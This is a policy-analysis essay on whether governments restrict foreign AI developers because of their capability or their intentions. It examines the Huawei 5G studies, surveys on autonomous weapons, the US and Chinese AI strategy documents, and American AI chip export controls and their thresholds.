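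The Soviet Union was building up its forces throughout Carter's presidency, yet Carter and his two main advisers disagreed about its aims, and none of them cited the buildup to explain his view. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, decided during 1978 that Soviet involvement in Africa was part of a larger plan to expand. That February he gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, with no entry for military capability. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were only taking opportunities as they arose. Carter wavered, but changed his mind when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna that June and believed they had reached an understanding, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. Vance still thought after the invasion that Soviet motives were mainly defensive.

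American intelligence agencies instead judged Soviet aims by Soviet strength, though they reached different conclusions. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau considered the Soviet Union opportunistic, while the military agencies considered it expansionist. The agencies that thought Soviet forces were weaker also thought Soviet aims were more moderate. One estimate predicted that assertive Soviet behaviour would probably continue as long as Moscow saw its own strength rising and the West's declining.

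Across the three cases, Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two theses. All three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, and the article covers how observers form beliefs, while her later book covers the effect on policy. Even so, her finding makes official documents harder to interpret. An intelligence report that dwells on a foreign developer's chips and models may be an argument about what the developer's government intends, and a word count would wrongly treat it as evidence that states respond to capabilities. It is safer to follow one agency over time and check whether decision-makers paid attention to its reports. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo, leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

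### Other reasons for the same measure

Trade interests can explain a restriction that officials justify on security grounds, because a ban on a foreign developer helps domestic competitors whether or not the developer is dangerous. They can also explain looser controls, when exporters persuade a government to let them sell. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls. If Chinese developers were improving and American opinion of the Chinese government was not, neither capability nor perceived intent would predict looser controls, and revenue would be an obvious alternative explanation. Trade is also a likely motive when a government restricts only foreign products that have a domestic competitor.

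Domestic politics can change policy while the foreign developer stays the same. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. Pew also contrasts Donald Trump's talk of "global dominance" with Joe Biden's emphasis on keeping AI from adversaries who might use it for cyberattacks or military purposes. A new president might therefore change a policy, or the reasons given for it, without learning anything new about China. Some people who warn about China may also have something to gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that some of them probably believe what they say, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

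Governments also act because a powerful ally asks them to. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* describes how the United States pressed Japan, Britain and Germany to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, out of their new mobile networks, while China pressed them to let it in. If ten allies follow an American ban, all eleven bans may reflect a single judgement of the threat. Measures that a government took before the pressure began are better evidence of its own opinion.

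Concern about data is harder to classify. A chatbot that stores conversations abroad can expose secrets even if its model is mediocre, so the concern need not be about capability. But it usually rests on a belief that somebody abroad would misuse the data, which is a judgement about intent. A government worried mainly about storage should object to the company's app but let its own offices run a downloaded copy of the model on their own computers. If it forbids both, it probably fears something else, such as hidden instructions in the model or growing dependence on a foreign supplier.

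Finally, officials may misjudge capability. In their *South China Morning Post* article on the Pew survey, Seth and Quaggin report that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent considered them equal and 33 per cent were unsure. Opinion this divided leaves plenty of room for error. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an earlier survey report, cites a 2018 estimate that put China's AI capability at about half of America's, and warns that exaggerating China's capability could worsen tensions. A restriction that looks unrelated to capability when compared with test scores may still follow closely from what officials believed at the time. The right measure is therefore the estimate officials had when they decided, even if later evidence proved it wrong.

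### Balance of threat and China's technology

*China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) applies Walt's theory to China's emerging technologies from 2017 to 2023. The article, in the *Chinese Political Science Review*, covers semiconductors, quantum computing, big data and networked devices as well as AI.

Papageorgiou and colleagues measured China's total power by its progress in these fields, using patents, publications, market shares and international rankings. They assessed offensive capability by looking at military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. They assessed aggressive intentions by looking at covert operations, which include cyberattacks, espionage, disinformation and theft of intellectual property. One source they cite records 237 cyber operations by the Chinese state between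 2005 and 2022. The researchers left out nearness, Walt's remaining source of threat, because digital technologies cross borders easily.

Papageorgiou and colleagues found three degrees of balancing against China. The mildest was diplomatic coordination, such as the Trade and Technology Council between the United States and the European Union. Next came bans and export controls, including the exclusion of Huawei from mobile networks and the Dutch and Japanese limits on sales of chipmaking equipment. The strongest was strategic alignment in groups that left China out, such as AUKUS, in which Australia, Britain and the United States cooperate on AI as well as submarines. They conclude that balance of threat explains these choices better than balance of power, because the United States was still the strongest state and the others were not resisting it.

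That is a fair point against a theory of power alone, at least for the American allies, but not for the United States, which had no stronger rival than China to balance against. It also doesn't show that the allies were responding to Chinese intentions, because the article counts following American recommendations as a form of balancing. Papageorgiou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the states they studied were already American allies. They answer that some cooperation did not involve the United States, such as Germany's with TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. But a German government could want a chip factory for the jobs and the supply of chips.

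Papageorgiou and colleagues call their study a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a proper test. The study covers only one suspected threat, China, which by their evidence was powerful, militarily ambitious and aggressive all at once, so it can't be used to rank the sources of threat. It doesn't show how governments would have treated an equally advanced China that did little spying, or a less advanced one that did a lot.

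The measures for the two explanations also overlap. A successful cyber operation takes skill, so the number of operations partly reflects capability. American officials treated military-civil fusion as a sign of bad intentions, but the article uses it to measure offensive strength.

### Seventy governments and Huawei

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) compares how 70 states with large or medium-sized economies treated Huawei. The company and the Chinese government were the same in every case, so differences in treatment must come from the states' own circumstances or from how they saw China. This design is nearly the reverse of the four comparisons, which keep the observer fixed and vary the developer.

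Christie and colleagues used news reports to place each state on a four-point scale according to its policy on Huawei's 5G equipment as of 15 October 2021. They found 18 states that used the equipment without apparent restriction, 23 that remained open to it, 23 where the government or the main operators had largely turned away from it, and six with a full ban (Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden). They then used ordered logistic regression, a method for ranked outcomes with no fixed distance between the ranks, to see which factors were associated with stricter policies.

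Dependence on American protection gave the most consistent results. The percentages below are the model's predictions for an otherwise average state.

| State's tie to the United States | Chance of unrestricted use | Chance of a full ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alliance or partnership | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Alliance or partnership | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest American troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most American troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
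| No arms from the United States | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest share of arms from the United States | 7.5% | 18.1% |

States with larger economies and military budgets also tended to be stricter, perhaps because they could better withstand Chinese retaliation. Distance from Beijing made no detectable difference. States that got a larger share of their imports from China were more accepting of Huawei, but no other trade measure mattered. Christie and colleagues conclude that patron-client theory, in which weaker states comply with the power that protects them, explains the pattern best, and that balance of threat explains it only in part.

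The study is good evidence that alliance ties matter, but a poor test of balance of threat. Christie and colleagues left out the factor that Walt thinks is often crucial, perceived aggressive intentions, which they call "virtually impossible to operationalize". They also allowed for a perceived threat from China to make a state either stricter or more accepting, since Walt expects some weak states to bandwagon, so almost any result would have fitted one of their predictions.

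A state may host American troops out of fear. Japan hosts many of them partly because it worries about China, and it might have banned Huawei without any American request. On the study's scale, a state could also qualify as restrictive by signing a 5G security agreement with the United States, so the outcome partly measures the same ties to Washington that the study uses to predict it.

Christie and colleagues also tested each theory in a separate regression, because 70 states are too few for a model with many variables. They therefore never compared the alliance measures with the measures of power in the same model. The power and distance model fit slightly better than the alliance model. Its log-likelihood, which is nearer zero when the fit is better, was −106.7 for 70 states, compared with −111.4 for 68, even though having fewer states normally brings the figure nearer zero. This is only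 weak evidence for Walt's theory, since rich countries may be better able to afford Huawei's competitors, but it makes the ranking of the theories less secure than the article's conclusion suggests.

### Survey experiments

Researchers can't assign intentions to real governments, but they can randomly vary what survey respondents learn about a foreign country. The closest experiments are about AI weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 people in the United States and found more support for developing lethal autonomous weapons among those who learned that rivals or allies were already doing so. If people respond only to hostile intent, learning about an ally's programme should not increase support. Respondents may have feared falling behind any other country, or concluded that the weapons were more acceptable than they had thought. Competition from other countries did not change their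 support for global cooperation to limit such weapons.

A poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), gives a rough idea of how large such a change might be. In general, 39 per cent of people supported developing autonomous weapons, but 53 per cent supported it if other countries developed them first. The 14-point difference is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the pollsters changed the question instead of randomly giving people different information.

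Changing the opponent had less effect. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues described the opponent to respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They found no significant difference in support for autonomous weapons. But both opponents were plainly hostile, so the experiment varied the kind of opponent more than its intentions.

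Fear of AI may also increase support for using it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the study's prediction. The researchers suggest that some respondents worry about AI because they think it is powerful. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns AI in general rather than its developers.

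None of these experiments varied a foreign developer's capability and its aims separately. A new experiment could describe a company to each respondent in one of four ways, as leading or lagging and as friendly or hostile, and ask whether the government should restrict it. If people multiply the two factors as Singer proposed, moving from lagging to leading should raise support for restrictions much more when the company is hostile. It would be useful to ask officials the same questions, since the leaders and analysts Yarhi-Milo studied disagreed about the evidence even when they worked for the same president.

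## What do national AI strategies name as the threat?

The American and Chinese governments both describe AI as a contest, but their strategies reflect different worries. American officials write mostly about keeping a lead over rivals they assume are hostile. Chinese officials write about catching up and, increasingly, about doing without foreign suppliers.

Four documents contain most of the evidence. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued an AI development plan in July 2017, and the Chinese legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy, in March 2026. The White House published an AI action plan in July 2025 and a national-security memorandum on AI in June 2026. All four come from the two countries with the leading developers. A government that buys most of its AI from abroad would probably write more about dependence and less about who is ahead.

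### Three kinds of fear

A passage expresses fear of capability if the worry would apply even to a rival with no bad intentions. It expresses fear of a rival's aims if the worry comes from what the rival wants or how it behaves. It expresses fear of dependence if the worry is that somebody could withhold or tamper with something the country needs.

Dependence overlaps with the other two categories, because a supplier does harm only if it can cut off the buyer and chooses to. It still deserves its own category because a government can end its dependence by making the product itself or finding a second supplier, without weakening the first supplier or changing its intentions.

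A paragraph near the start of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) accuses previous administrations of slowing the adoption of AI with bureaucracy, a complaint about domestic opponents that names no foreign threat. It also blames them for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", which expresses fear of dependence, though the vendors are presumably American. It then says that competitors "continued to develop and deploy their own AI" for military and intelligence purposes, which expresses fear of capability. It adds that these competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", which is a judgement of character and the closest the paragraph comes to fear of aims.

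So one paragraph contains all three fears and a partisan complaint, and a single label would hide most of that. The passage on competitors also shows a weakness in the method, because even a plain statement about capability may rest on an earlier judgement of intentions. Few Americans would worry if they read that Britain had continued to develop its own AI, but calling countries "competitors" gives readers a reason to worry before they learn what those countries can do. If Rosato is right that a state's domestic character reveals little about its intentions, a government's disregard for civil liberties is also weak evidence of what it plans to do to other states.

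### China: from a gap to a battle

In 2017 China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that "the world's major developed countries" were trying to seize the initiative (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It named no rival in its assessment of the strategic situation, and came closest to describing a threat when it called China's position in national security and international competition "more complex".

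The planners were more specific about China's weaknesses. China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents, and they claimed that it led in speech and image recognition. But it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it had far too few leading researchers. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

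| Deadline | Target for the core AI industry | Target for related industries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

These figures are targets for the size of the industry, so they don't show what the government intended to spend.

Most of this language reflects a mild fear of capability. The planners treated foreign progress as a standard to reach, and their strategic assessment described no harm that a foreign developer might do. The timing also fits, since AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten leading human players in 2016 and 2017, and Chinese analysts had noticed. But the planners also gave domestic reasons, including slower economic growth, an ageing population and the wish to maintain social stability.

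The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in a translation from EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, gives a gloomier account of the world. It warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and describes rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever". Chinese officials often use "hegemony and power politics" to refer to the United States, though the plan doesn't name it there. These complaints are about how other powers behave, so they count as fear of aims. But they come from an opening chapter about China's whole situation, so they can't be read as a judgment of AI developers.

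On technology, the planners write mainly about dependence. In a section on winning "the battle for key core technologies", they promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. The 2017 plan listed high-end chips among a dozen or so shortcomings, but in 2026 integrated circuits come first in the list of priorities. The planners also want an "independent, controllable" combination of hardware and software. Among other measures, the government will offer prizes for successful research, increase tax deductions for companies' research spending and buy more Chinese innovations. It will also study whether to build very large computing clusters.

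Some of the plan makes sense only for a country short of chips. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that American export controls are pushing China to get more from its existing hardware. The government wants to send computing jobs to underused datacentres, stop local officials from building unnecessary ones, and move organisations onto shared cloud services. Schaefer cites estimates from a state-backed think tank that cloud utilisation is about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. She adds that the state can reduce waste directly but can do little more to speed up chip research.

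American developers' declared intentions have had much less visible influence. A government that took OpenAI and Anthropic at their word about AGI would probably make it a central concern. The Chinese planners mention "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in a list that also covers AI agents and robots. Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to the same forum, finds official Chinese signals about AGI sparse and says the government has focused on present uses of AI. Chinese officials may doubt the American predictions, or they may take them seriously and prefer not to say so in a public plan.

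### The United States: dominance and off switches

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by claiming that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The three officials who signed the introduction argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This argument applies to any rival, friendly or hostile, so it is about capability. It is also close to Mearsheimer's view that great powers seek to dominate their own region, though the officials' ambitions are global.

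The officials believe that the United States already leads in datacentre construction, computing hardware and models, so they fear losing that lead. The government's online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* contrasts American energy capacity, which it describes as stagnant since the 1970s, with China's rapid expansion of its electricity grid. The full text, dated 23 July and reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), adds that other countries, including adversaries, have "raced ahead" in collecting scientific data.

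The White House names China when it discusses influence. It complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it wants American diplomats to resist. It also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party "talking points". The center is also asked to look for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in adversaries' systems. These concerns are about intentions rather than capabilities, because a weak model can repeat propaganda or contain a backdoor as easily as a strong one.

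Domestic politics complicates that classification. The White House also wants the federal government to buy models only from developers whose systems are free from "ideological bias", and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Officials who suspect American models of political bias would probably check Chinese models for it too, regardless of their views on China's foreign policy.

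The White House's AI action plan calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications so that rivals cannot make allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* describes the American plan as itself an attempt to create dependence on American products. If both descriptions are right, American officials object to allies depending on China, not to their depending on a foreign supplier in general. That objection reflects either a judgement about China's intentions or a preference for American sales.

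The plan relies on powers that can hurt allies as well as rivals. It proposes new export controls on components of chipmaking equipment and ways to check where advanced chips are. The White House wants allies to adopt similar controls. If they instead sell what American companies may not, it suggests using secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule. That rule extends American licensing requirements to some goods made abroad with American technology.

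The White House's NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, refers to "adversaries and strategic competitors" without naming any country. It seeks "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It directs the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI technology and its uses, along with foreign AI policies that threaten the United States. It also aims to protect American developers from "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission.

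The most unusual concern in the memorandum is dependence on American companies. It requires the national-security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to switch off or degrade an AI system that the armed forces rely on, or to alter it substantially without the government's approval. The test is capability for suppliers and enemies alike, so a company that kept an off switch would fail it even if its intentions were excellent.

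Elsewhere, the memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. So although a supplier's power to interfere determines the terms of its contract, it can lose the contract because of its conduct. The memorandum also gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. Having several suppliers reduces the harm that any one of them could do, whatever its intentions.

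The two American documents therefore treat dependence differently. Allies may rely on American suppliers because Washington considers those suppliers safe, but the American armed forces may not rely on any supplier's goodwill, even an American one's. Jervis's reasoning about trust offers one explanation. An army could lose a battle if its targeting system stopped working, which is more serious than an ally losing its office software, so the army needs more assurance before it trusts anyone.

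| Document | Whom it names | Main fears | Money or powers attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's AI plan of July 2017, in DigiChina's translation | "Major developed countries" | Falling behind | Industry targets of over 1 trillion yuan (core) and 10 trillion yuan (related) by 2030 |
| White House action plan, July 2025 | China and unnamed adversaries | Losing the lead; Chinese influence; allies' dependence on rivals | Export controls, procurement rules, tariffs on uncooperative allies |
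| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026, in EUCLERA's translation | No country in its assessment of the world | Dependence on foreign technology; "hegemony and power politics" | Research funding, tax deductions, public purchasing |
| White House memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | No country | Losing the lead; suppliers able to disable military AI | Contract terms and terminations, intelligence collection; no sum of money |

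### What the changes follow

China's last two five-year plans show change over time better than the 2017 and 2026 plans do, because both five-year plans cover the whole economy. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counts six mentions of AI in the 2021 plan and 52 in the 2026 plan. Xi Jinping led China throughout, so a change of government can't explain the increase.

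Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that Chinese officials drafted the earlier plan before the American chip controls of 2022 to 2025, and before generative AI became the main field of technological competition. Both changes came within the same five years, so timing alone cannot show how much each influenced the later plan, but its contents offer some evidence. Much of the new material concerns AI in factories, schools and hospitals, which any government might include as the technology became more useful. The emphasis on replacing foreign chips is more likely a response to the controls. Chinese planners knew in 2017 that they lacked good chips of their own, and by 2026 the American government had shown that it would take advantage of this.

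Relative power explains the Chinese language less well. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence in the new plan. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials still saw themselves as catching up. The planners list a "profound shift" in the international balance of power among the developments that favour China, yet in the same paragraph they warn that hegemony has become more threatening. If their sense of threat depended only on relative power, it should have eased as China's position improved. This is evidence that American conduct matters to them, but only modest evidence, because the shift they describe is in the general balance of power and may not hold for AI. A rising country may also expect more resistance simply because it is rising.

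In the United States, the change of president explains the shift in emphasis from misuse to dominance better than anything a foreign developer did. The action plan takes its central aim from an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, which called on the country to retain its dominance in AI. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only three days earlier, and the alarm on American stock markets came the following week. Chinese developers' progress may have made the race easier to win support for by July, but Trump had already adopted the goal. Pew's contrast between his talk of dominance and Joe Biden's emphasis on misuse also supports this explanation.

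Commentators disagree about the direction of the next change, NSPM-11. The Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption, because it replaced a memorandum from Biden's presidency. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats it as part of a move towards caution, together with an executive order of 2 June under which developers may voluntarily show new models to the government before release. The two readings are compatible because they compare NSPM-11 with different policies. It puts more weight on speed than Biden's policy did, and more on supervising companies than Trump's did in his first year.

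A new president could explain the shift that the Small Wars Journal describes, but not the one that Klare describes, since Trump was in office before and after it. Advancing AI capability is a plausible explanation for the second shift. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, presents the June order as an attempt to balance innovation against security risks as AI improves. But the order seeks early access from mostly American developers, so any capability the White House was responding to was largely that of American companies.

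None of these changes clearly follows a change in a rival's stated goals. China had declared its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 eight years before the action plan, and American officials did not need a new Chinese announcement to start writing about dominance. American declarations may have had more effect in Beijing, where officials could easily cite "global dominance" as an example of the hegemony they complain about. But the Five-Year Plan's technology sections concentrate on chips, which the United States had withheld.

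### How far to trust the texts

Strategies are public documents, and officials can record their greatest fears elsewhere. NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex within 90 days, which is the natural place to name countries and companies, so the absence of China from the memorandum itself is weak evidence of a softer view. China's own action plan on AI governance doesn't mention the United States or any other country, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. That omission is no easier to interpret, because a government that hopes to lead international rule-making has good reason to avoid naming enemies, whatever it thinks of them.

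Both plans also address domestic readers. The American plan attacks "radical climate dogma" and the Biden administration, and the Chinese plan repeatedly affirms Xi's position at the head of the Party. Citing a foreign threat helps an American official argue for less regulation and a Chinese ministry argue for a larger research budget.

Word counts have further problems when the texts are translations. EUCLERA's version of the Five-Year Plan describes certain measures as "unconventional", while MIT FutureTech's article calls them "extraordinary", which sounds more like an emergency. Even in English, a change of wording can be hard to classify. Just Security recounts that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the Paris AI summit of 2025. The new name could refer to hostile states, criminals or dangerous models.

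The powers attached to a strategy are usually better evidence of what a government sees as a threat than the strategy's wording, because governments have to give something up to use those powers. A ban on selling chips, for example, takes customers away from the country's own companies, while an official can write about hegemony or dominance without any such sacrifice. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, calls China's 15th Five-Year Plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

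## What do export controls on AI chips respond to?

American export controls on AI chips usually require a licence only when the chip is powerful and officials distrust the buyer, which fits Singer's formula. But officials can distrust a buyer without thinking it hostile. A friendly country with weak customs checks might let chips through to China, so a licence requirement can reflect concern about where the chips will end up as well as about the buyer's intentions.

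### How powerful is the chip?

The October 2022 controls covered chips for China that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The controls included this connection threshold because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, then made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the US government removed the connection threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around that threshold.

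The 2023 rule measures speed by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to represent a number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length roughly cancels this out. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP hardly changes.

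The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could escape the controls by spreading the same computing power over several small chips. The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, gives the limits of a second category, which covers two kinds of chip:

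- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The table applies these thresholds to three Nvidia chips, using commonly reported specifications for the A800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
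| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not controlled (slow connections) | Controlled |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H20 falls outside the first part of the second category because its total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points below the threshold, and outside the second part because its performance density is 0.3 below. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to stay under these thresholds.

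The change in 2023 looks like a response to capability. Officials tightened the controls because some chips below the old thresholds were, in the government's words, "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". They could reach that conclusion without changing their view of China's aims. But officials measured only part of what a chip can do. TPP ignores memory, and the H20 reportedly reads its memory faster than the H100 does, which makes it much better at running trained models than its TPP suggests.

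### Who is it for?

The 2022 controls applied to China, including Macau. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, extended them to other countries in three of its existing groups. Countries are in group D:1 because of national security concerns, in D:4 because of concerns about missile technology, and in D:5 because they are under an American arms embargo. The bureau exempted countries that also belong to group A:5 or A:6, which consist mostly of American partners.

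| Buyer under the October 2023 rule | Licence needed? | Usual answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a listed D:1 or D:4 country that is not in D:5 | Yes | Approval |
| In a D:5 country or Macau | Yes | Denial |
| Anywhere, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau | Yes | Denial |
| Anywhere else | No | |

Under this rule, a Chinese company's datacentre in France can't easily buy an H100, while a French company's datacentre nearby can buy one without a licence. The chip and location are the same, so the different treatment must be due to ownership. The bureau feared that Chinese companies would set up datacentres abroad to train models they could not train at home.

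Membership of D:5 is a crude measure of hostility to the United States. The group includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Somalia and South Sudan, whose arms embargoes have more to do with civil war. Neither of those two has a frontier AI developer, so fear of their capability is not a good explanation for their inclusion either. The bureau seems to have used a convenient list that happened to contain the countries it most distrusted.

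For China, the bureau did state a reason. It wrote that China wanted advanced chips and AI models to help it overtake the United States and American allies in military strength. This is a claim about China's intentions, but a balance-of-power theorist would expect any rival to want to become stronger.

The bureau also has rules about military use, which depend on what a particular buyer will do with a product. The controls on advanced chips went further and applied to a Chinese online retailer as well as to the Chinese army. One reason is China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which a civilian buyer might share its computing power with the armed forces. A restriction on the whole country therefore reflects a belief about the Chinese government more than about each customer.

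### Friends in the middle tier

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended these controls to most of the world. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and gave companies until May to comply. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025). How easily a buyer could get a licence or an exemption depended on which of three tiers its country was in.

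| Tier | Members | Treatment of chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | National limit, with exceptions for small orders and approved datacentres |
| Third | Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

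The limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards it, but according to JD Supra, a legal news service, sellers had to notify the bureau before shipping any such order of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more.

The clause on weights covered closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries outside the first tier. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open one. These exemptions made sense for a limit on capability, since withholding a model does little good if a rival can download a better one. But developers in the first tier could move their weights among friendly countries, so trust mattered too.

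India, Poland and Switzerland were in group A:5 and Israel was in A:6, so buyers based there needed no licence under the 2023 rule. Fifteen months later the same bureau proposed to limit how many chips the four countries could have. None had become noticeably more hostile to the United States, and Poland was a NATO ally. Fear of their capability doesn't explain the limit either, because Germany could do more with a large stock of chips than Poland could and had no limit.

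The bureau did not explain why it put each country in its tier, so any explanation is partly a guess. Some first-tier countries were useful for enforcement, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make the chips or the equipment for making them. Officials may also have doubted whether other countries could stop chips from being resold or weights from being stolen. That doubt is more about a friendly country's competence than its aims. It would also explain why the limit depended on quantity, because a smuggler can do more harm where there are more chips.

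Restrictions on American companies suggest that officials also wanted to keep the largest concentrations of computing power in the United States and a few close partners, where no other government could seize them. To get general permission to build datacentres abroad, an American cloud company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the first tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. Officials presumably did not suspect Microsoft or Amazon of hostile intentions. The limits on middle-tier countries such as India and Poland are therefore better evidence of concern about where capability accumulates than of distrust of those countries' intentions.

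The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. It complained that the rule burdened companies and offended the dozens of countries demoted to a second tier. It did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Commerce made the announcement in a press release, and Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked Congress's chief auditor whether the press release itself counted as a rule.

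Trump was touring the Gulf that week and announced plans for large datacentres with American chips in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These chips are much more powerful than any the department has let Nvidia sell to China.

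Trust may explain part of this. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, a sacrifice that was better evidence of its intentions than a promise. But both Gulf governments also promised large investments in the United States, and Nvidia gained two rich customers. The agreements don't show which of these persuaded the administration.

### The H20 and the H200

The controls on exporting Nvidia and AMD chips to China changed direction several times after Trump returned to office.

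| Date | American decision | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Required a licence to sell the H20 to China | |
| July 2025 | Told Nvidia it would license the H20 | Commerce secretary linked it to talks on rare earths |
| August 2025 | Agreed terms for licences | Nvidia and AMD to pay 15 per cent of revenue from chip sales to China |
| December 2025 | Trump announced that he would allow the H200 | 25 per cent fee to the government |
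| January 2026 | Wrote the H200 decision into the export rules | Volume limit, testing, no military use |

Nvidia's H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. Within eight months the administration went from blocking the H20 to allowing a chip far above the old thresholds. In the summer of 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said the United States would not sell China even its third-best chips. When the H200 rule appeared, Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) described the chip as Nvidia's second most powerful.

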